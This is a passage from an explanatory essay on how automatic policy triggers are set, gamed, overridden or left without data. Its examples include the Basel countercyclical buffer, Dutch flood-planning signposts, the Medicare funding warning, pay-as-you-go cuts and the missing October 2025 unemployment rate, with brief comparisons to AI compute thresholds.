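Requiring many conditions to be met at once is dangerous when missing a crisis is worse than a false alarm. If a real pandemic had a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it would meet all five only 59 percent of the time. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had five conditions. France's rule for its highest alert also required both a high infection rate and crowded intensive care units. Yang and colleagues tested only the intensive care condition, but adding the infection rate could not have made the alert earlier.

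Extended Benefits uses both methods, with "or" between its triggers and "and" between the rate and the lookback within two of them.

### A threshold drawn from past banking crises

Bank supervisors have published an unusually full account of how they chose a threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, they wanted banks to build up extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, while lending was booming. The Basel Committee, which brings together supervisors from many countries, published *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) to explain when to require this extra capital.

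Its indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = private debt as a percentage of GDP − the long-term trend of that percentage

Comparing debt with its trend allows for the tendency of debt to grow as a financial system develops. Below a gap of 2 percentage points, the guide calls for no extra capital. Above 10 points, it calls for the normal maximum, 2.5 percent of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Between the two, the requirement rises in a straight line:

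buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. The buffer rises gradually with the gap, without the sudden jump of most triggers, so an error of half a point in the gap makes little difference.

The committee chose the two levels by looking at past crises. Banks would have up to a year to raise the capital, so the committee wanted the gap to pass the lower level two or three years before a crisis but to stay below it in normal times. The upper level had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before the worst crises. Levels of 2 and 10 fitted these aims best.

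In Britain, the gap passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the country's banking crisis, but did not reach 10 until the third quarter of 2006. If banks had been given a year's notice, the full buffer would have come into force just as the crisis began.

The indicator also clearly missed some crises. The gap averaged about −11 points in Germany and −6 in Japan in the year before their crises of 2007 and 2008. The committee attributed both to banks' international exposures, which do not appear in domestic debt figures. In the late 1990s, by contrast, the guide would have required extra capital in Germany, although no full crisis followed.

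Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared the gap with five other indicators, including house prices and growth in lending, using data from 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The gap gave the best warning two to five years ahead. Closer to a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments did better. The gap was less reliable in emerging economies, although the data included few crises there.

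#### Objections to the gap

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were about as large as the gap itself. The debt figures changed little, but each new quarter of data altered the estimated trend. At the end of 2001 and again in mid-2003, the gap calculated at the time would have triggered a higher capital requirement, while the revised gap would not. They concluded that the buffer would have slowed the economy further after the 2001 recession.

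Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the gap only has to predict crises, and that a version calculated with hindsight predicts them better only when they are less than a year away. This is a good defense of using the gap to forecast crises across many countries, but it is less reassuring for a country that tightens lending because of a trend that later disappears.

Regulators who followed the guide mechanically would also demand more capital in recessions, which could make banks lend even less. Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, showed that the gap tends to be high when economic growth is low, because debt adjusts slowly while GDP falls. They preferred to adjust capital requirements using GDP growth.

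Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found only a weak relationship across 53 countries, and it disappeared when they excluded crises and periods when the buffer would have been zero. But excluding crises assumes that officials would already have released the buffer, which they would not have done if they had followed the gap. Britain's gap, for example, kept growing during its crisis, from 14 points in the third quarter of 2007 to almost 24 in early 2009.

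The Basel Committee recognized this problem and treats switching off differently from switching on. Banks get notice of an increase, but a reduction takes effect immediately. The committee found no reliable indicator for triggering the release. Bank profits sometimes rose during crises, and companies' borrowing costs also jumped when no banking crisis followed. It therefore left the release to judgment. For increases, it told authorities to use the gap as a starting point but not to follow it mechanically.

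A trend can also hide a long boom, much as the lookback hides a long slump. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that the Dutch gap gave a warning from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis didn't come until 2008. However, the committee's 2010 figures, which used a narrower measure of credit, put the gap at almost 20 points in the year before the crisis. Whether an indicator appears to have worked can therefore depend on which debts the statisticians count.

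Some shocks, such as pandemics, cannot be predicted from debt figures. Current guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, allow authorities to keep the buffer above zero in normal times so that they can release it in a sudden shock. This makes the "on" trigger less important, but banks must hold extra capital in years when nothing goes wrong.

### When the indicator becomes a target

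In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart argued that an indicator may stop being useful once policy depends on it, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. A German district that tested less, or an AI developer that stopped training just short of a compute threshold, would lower the indicator without reducing the danger.

The best protection is an indicator that the affected people cannot easily change without also reducing the danger. Hospital admissions are harder to manipulate than test results, because very ill people need care whatever the rules are. For its credit-to-GDP gap, the Basel Committee counts all private borrowing, including bonds and loans from non-bank lenders. If it counted only bank loans, banks could lower the gap by moving their lending elsewhere, without reducing the country's debt.

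Officials can also track a second indicator that has no automatic consequences, so nobody has a reason to distort it. If the official indicator begins to diverge from it, somebody may be gaming the trigger.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis point out that an indicator can also stop predicting crises because the policy works. If extra capital prevents banking crises, large gaps will no longer lead to them, and the record will look like a series of false alarms. Austin's hospitals did not run out of intensive care beds in January 2021, which someone could cite as proof that the red stage was unnecessary. To judge a trigger fairly, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually with a model or a comparison with similar places.

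### Setting a threshold without a history

Few countries have had more than two banking crises since good records began, so the Basel Committee had to pool data from many countries. A new technology may not have caused any disasters yet. Planners preparing for climate change have a similar problem, because past floods are a poor guide to floods in a warmer world.

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe how the Dutch Delta Programme, a national plan against floods and water shortages, decides when to act. The planners carry out some measures now and keep others in reserve. For each measure, they estimate the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough. They then count back from that point by the time needed to build a replacement, which gives the last safe moment to decide. This lead-time calculation requires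 knowledge of the defenses but not a record of disasters.

Next they choose which indicators to watch. This literature calls the indicators "signposts" and often calls the threshold a "trigger". Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) use both terms for the system for deciding when to activate the next step of a plan.

Haasnoot and colleagues want a signpost to be measurable, reliable and early enough to allow action. It should also persuade the people who have to act and fit the way their institutions make decisions. These aims conflict, because flood damage is persuasive but serious floods are so rare that a trend may take decades to appear. Average river flow in summer changes sooner and more clearly, but few voters worry about it. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend watching a combination of signposts.

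They also show how to test a signpost against simulated futures instead of past records. They simulated many weather records for a world that warms by 4°C by 2100 and asked when a statistician would notice that Dutch summers were getting drier. In half of the simulations, the shortage of rain showed a clear trend by a date between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to appear. If a new reservoir took 20 years to build, planners could add 20 years to each of these dates and check whether the reservoir would be ready when they needed it. They might find that they had to start building before either signal appeared.

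Weak evidence can still trigger a cheap response. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by how likely they are to be due to chance: less than 5 percent for a strong signal, 5 to 15 percent for a moderate one and up to 25 percent for a weak one. A weak signal might start a study, and a strong one might start construction. When research suggested that the sea could rise faster than the Dutch plan assumed, the Delta Programme ordered more research and did not change its construction schedule.

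The method has had little testing. When Haasnoot and colleagues wrote, the Delta Programme had not yet put its monitoring system into use and had no numerical thresholds. It looked only for a trend or a change in how often something happened. That may be enough for slow changes in climate, but a fast-moving danger needs a number agreed on beforehand.

Anthropic applied the same backward reasoning to AI with its former sixfold margin, but a margin in effective compute lasts for less time as progress speeds up. A sixfold margin lasts about ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and about five if progress is twice as fast.

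Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but a government may not need an exact figure to decide whether to act. Suppose experts' estimates range from 2 to 40 percent. If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 percent, and all the experts should favor acting. If it would do only four times as much harm, the threshold is 20 percent, and the experts' estimates fall on both sides of it. Choosing a measure that does less harm in a false alarm lowers the threshold, so it can settle a disagreement that more forecasting would not.

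Thresholds set this way will need correction, and Haasnoot and colleagues expect both signposts and their critical values to change as knowledge improves.

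## How triggers are overridden, repealed or left without data

A trigger with a well-chosen threshold can still fail to take effect. In November 2025, Congress canceled hundreds of billions of dollars in automatic spending cuts about two months before they were due. A week later, the Labor Department announced that it would not publish an unemployment rate for October because nobody had collected the data. Courts can also strike down a trigger, but American courts seldom have.

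### What American courts allow

In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could make a law's revival depend on a fact found by the president. It rejected the argument that this gave him some of the legislative power that the Constitution gives to Congress. A ban on British and French imports had expired in 1810, but Congress let the president revive it against one country if the other stopped interfering with American trade. In November 1810 the president proclaimed that France had met the condition, according to PastPaperHero's *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, and the ban on British goods returned.

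In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a looser condition. The president could suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from any country whose own tariffs he considered unequal and unreasonable. LexPlug's *Field v. Clark* notes that two justices objected that this required a policy judgment, whereas the condition in the earlier case was a clear event. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, the many failed challenges since then suggest that only sweeping grants of power with no standard are at risk. A trigger with a published number is a far narrower grant.

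The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a deficit trigger in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 Act set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991, and required across-the-board cuts if the deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a stated sum. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, determined the size of the cuts, and the president had to order them. Only Congress could remove the Comptroller General. The Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the law, so it objected to the Comptroller General's role, not to the formula. Congress fixed the Act in 1987 by having the president's budget office determine the cuts instead.

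### The Medicare funding warning

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled people, gets part of its money from dedicated payroll taxes and premiums, and much of the rest from general tax revenue. In 2003, Congress added a trigger based on the share that comes from general revenue. If Medicare's trustees expect that share to exceed 45 percent in the current year or any of the next six, they issue a finding. Findings in two consecutive years produce a "funding warning", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2017). The president must then propose a law to reduce the share, and Congress must consider it under a special timetable.

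The first warning came in April 2007, and President Bush sent his proposal the following February. American Medical News (2008) reported that any member could have forced a vote if House leaders had not brought the bill to the floor by the end of July. Days before that deadline, the House voted 231 to 184 to suspend the procedure for the rest of that Congress, according to KFF Health News' *House Approves Delay of Medicare ‘Trigger’ Measure*. In January 2009, the House suspended it for another two years with one line in its new rules, which said the trigger "shall not apply". Neither suspension needed the agreement of the Senate or the president.

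Dingell (2008), in *Dingell on Rule Suspending Medicare "Trigger" for 110th Congress*, presented the first suspension as a way to protect Medicare. Other Democratic leaders called the trigger a gimmick for cutting the program. Republicans on the House Budget Committee replied in *Turning Off the Medicare Trigger* (2008) that the suspension was worse than doing nothing because it prevented a vote on any serious reform.

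The Democrats had a point about the formula, which favors some remedies over others. Suppose Medicare spends $500 billion, of which $240 billion, or 48 percent, comes from general revenue. Raising payroll taxes or premiums by $15 billion would bring the share down to 45 percent. Achieving the same with spending cuts would take about $27 billion, because cuts shrink total spending as well as the general-revenue part. Raising income taxes to pay for Medicare would not lower the share, since most income tax counts as general revenue.

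But the trigger could not cut anything by itself. The Congressional Research Service (2009) notes that Congress did not have to pass a bill and either chamber could change its own procedure by majority vote. In Kamin's terms, the trigger was an alarm bell. The House disabled it the first time it was activated.

The House had voted to suspend its part of the law, and the procedure came back into force there in 2011, when the second suspension ended. The trustees had repeated their finding every year, but no president had sent another proposal by April 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2012).

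### Pay-as-you-go cuts that have never happened

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 is meant to use automatic cuts to stop Congress from adding to deficits through tax cuts or mandatory spending, which continues each year without a new vote. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, records the average yearly cost of new laws on two running scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. If a session's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, OMB records $2 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $4 billion a year on the ten-year one. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the year when the session ends, the president must order cuts large enough to offset the larger amount.

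No president has ever ordered the automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (September 2026). Congress has passed 82 laws that kept costs off the scorecards used to trigger the cuts, and five others that reset the scorecards to zero. Four of those resets erased costs, and one, in 2018, erased a small net saving.

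| How costs escaped the trigger, 2010–2025 | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for existing policies in the 2010 Act | $0.40 trillion | $0.36 trillion |
| Emergency designations | $2.09 trillion | $2.04 trillion |
| Exemptions written into later laws | $4.70 trillion | $7.83 trillion |
| Balances reset to zero | $4.88 trillion | $6.85 trillion |
| Total | $12.07 trillion | $17.07 trillion |

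The largest reset followed the Republican tax and spending law of July 2025. That August, CBO (2025), which estimates costs for Congress, calculated that the president would have to order $415 billion in cuts for fiscal year 2026, including $45 billion from Medicare. OMB later put the total at $529 billion. But the PAYGO Act exempts Social Security, Medicaid and many other programs and limits Medicare cuts to 4 percent, so no more than about $200 billion could be cut, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. Applying the formula would have eliminated almost every program subject to cuts and still fallen short of the required total.

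Republicans had passed the July law with a simple majority in the Senate, but they needed 60 votes to cancel the cuts, which required support from some Democrats. They put the cancellation in the November funding bill that ended a government shutdown. A budget analyst at the Cato Institute said in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* that the cancellation "had nothing to do with appropriations".

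In January, OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) showed that no cuts were needed. In June, the scorecards in OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) carried over nothing from earlier sessions. The next order for cuts could come due only after the current session of Congress ends.

The Act may have discouraged some smaller unfunded bills, though these totals cannot show whether it did. It has not restrained the largest ones, probably because nobody expects Congress to allow such severe cuts.

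### Triggers that give and triggers that take away

Extended Benefits has paid out in several recessions, while the pay-as-you-go cuts have never taken effect. One likely reason is that if Congress canceled Extended Benefits in a recession, recipients would lose a weekly payment and know whom to blame. When Congress cancels the spending cuts, farmers, patients and other beneficiaries keep their money, and the cost of the larger national debt is spread across everyone and comes mostly in the future.

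Legislators have also weakened Extended Benefits, but less visibly. In 1981, Congress changed who counts as unemployed for the trigger, and states drop the trigger based on the total unemployment rate (TUR) when federal money ends. Few voters follow such details, and people who lose benefits as a result may never learn why.

Automatic cuts can survive if they are small. An amended version of the 1985 Act from *Bowsher* is still in effect, and it caused the 5.7 percent cut to the federal share of Extended Benefits. If a state passes the cut on to claimants, the Department of Labor advises it to warn them that an appeal against the cut itself will probably fail. A 5.7 percent cut is unpleasant but bearable, whereas the pay-as-you-go formula can require cutting more money than the affected programs have.

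AI thresholds resemble the pay-as-you-go cuts in this respect. The duties they trigger fall on a few companies that would notice at once if a threshold applied to them, while the public those duties protect would probably not notice a suspension.

### The month without an unemployment rate

A trigger also depends on somebody collecting and publishing its indicator. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, and ended with the November funding bill suspended the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that interviewers did not go back later to ask about October. For the first time, the Labor Department did not publish a monthly unemployment rate, The Washington Times (2025) reported. State rates for October were missing too, according to California EDD's *Federal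 Shutdown’s Aftermath Further Delays California Labor Market Data Reporting* (2025).

November's figures were also less reliable than usual. Only 64 percent of households responded, the lowest share on record. A change in the national rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 0.21 in September, partly because it was now measured over two months.

The missing October data created a problem for the TUR trigger, which uses a three-month average. The 2016 rule from the Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration, which oversees the program, bases that average on the most recent three months "for which data for all States is published". That wording seems to allow the department to skip October and average August, September and November. But the rule also refers to "the most recent 3-month period", which could mean three consecutive months.

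The choice could greatly affect when benefits begin. Suppose a state that passes the lookback had unemployment rates of 6.2 percent in August, 6.4 in September and 6.9 in November. Skipping October gives an average of 6.5 percent, just enough to switch benefits on. If the months must be consecutive, the first complete period after the gap is November to January. The District of Columbia did not announce its January rate until April 8, 2026, so on that reading workers in such a state might have waited until spring.

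The department's choice probably changed nobody's benefits. The highest unemployment rate in September was 6.2 percent, in the District of Columbia, the Kiowa County Press reported. No state has been on Extended Benefits since 2022. The District's rate reached 6.7 percent in December and January, according to the D.C. Department of Employment Services' *District of Columbia Unemployment Rate at 6.7 Percent in January* (2026). The District does not appear to have kept the TUR trigger after 2021, which would explain why Extended Benefits stayed off there.

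The missing month also affects the lookback in the autumns of 2026 and 2027, when the comparison includes October 2025. A state can still qualify under the lenient "either year" test by exceeding its rate in the other earlier year. The mandatory trigger would have no such alternative if its own figures went missing, because its lookback averages two years.

The figures for the mandatory trigger remained available during the shutdown because states count claims as they pay them. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025) gives a national insured unemployment rate of 1.3 percent for every week of October. The highest state rates in mid-November were only 2.3 percent, in New Jersey and Washington. The claims figures also showed part of the shutdown's effect, with about 33,000 federal civilian workers claiming benefits in the week ending November 8, compared with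 about 5,000 in mid-November of the previous year. A second indicator from a separate source is therefore useful even when it is less accurate, provided that the law lets either indicator trigger a response on its own.

Missing data is harder to notice with training-compute thresholds than with unemployment triggers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prints a dash where October's unemployment rate should be, but no public body measures every AI training run. Regulators rely on developers' own reports, so when they receive none, it may be because no model has crossed the threshold or because a developer has failed to report one. The European Commission can investigate, but it first needs a reason to suspect that a model exists. Requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs would give regulators a second source, though it would miss developers that train models on their own computers.

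### Designing an override

Some power to override a trigger is necessary, because a formula can give the wrong result and its indicator can become unavailable. An escape clause allows an override only under set conditions, rather than at will. It might require a recorded vote on the suspension alone, a written explanation of what has gone wrong with the trigger, and an expiry date after which the trigger resumes.

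The Medicare warning shows why expiry dates matter. When the House's suspensions expired, its procedure resumed without a vote to restore it. But the president's failure to send proposals had no end date and required no explanation.

The 2010 pay-as-you-go Act has an escape clause that lets Congress exclude a cost by designating it as an emergency. Almost all of the $2.09 trillion excluded from the five-year scorecard this way dates from 2010, after the financial crisis, and 2020, the first year of the pandemic. About a quarter of it came from a December 2010 law that extended tax cuts as well as unemployment benefits, so not all of it was crisis relief. Emergency designations account for only about 17 percent of everything that escaped that scorecard. For most of the total, Congress instead wrote exemptions into ordinary laws or erased the scorecard's balance.

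No escape clause can prevent this, because a legislature can always change its own statute. The Senate's 60-vote requirement did not prevent it in November 2025 either, because senators who wanted to reopen the government had to accept the cancellation in the same bill. A rule requiring a separate vote would at least have forced them to defend the cancellation on its own, though Congress could waive that rule too.

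A fast crisis may not leave time for a separate vote. Germany's emergency brake offered no faster alternative, since local officials could not suspend it. A better clause might let an official suspend a closure for a week or two, with published reasons, and require the legislature to approve any longer suspension. AI companies have far more freedom because they can rewrite their voluntary commitments as their models approach a threshold.

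### Whether triggers let legislators avoid blame

Elected representatives are supposed to answer for painful decisions, but when a school closes because incidence has reached 165, or a program loses money because a scorecard shows a debt, no legislator has voted for that closure or cut at that moment. Weaver found that one reason politicians adopt triggers is to avoid blame. The pay-as-you-go Act also let them take credit for fiscal discipline in 2010 and later for rescuing Medicare from cuts that Congress had set up.

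Defenders of triggers can reply that legislators also avoid blame by doing nothing. When emergency unemployment benefits expired in December 2013, no member of Congress had to vote to end them. With a trigger, benefits continue unless legislators vote to stop them, and that vote is on the record. Legislators also voted for the trigger's formula and can change it.

This is a good answer when voters can understand the formula and find out who wrote it. It is weaker for Extended Benefits, where a worker may lose 13 weeks of payments because of a lookback ratio that few people have heard of. If the trigger expired every few years, legislators would have to defend its terms again to renew it, but they might let it lapse instead, as the German parliament did with the emergency brake before the fourth wave.
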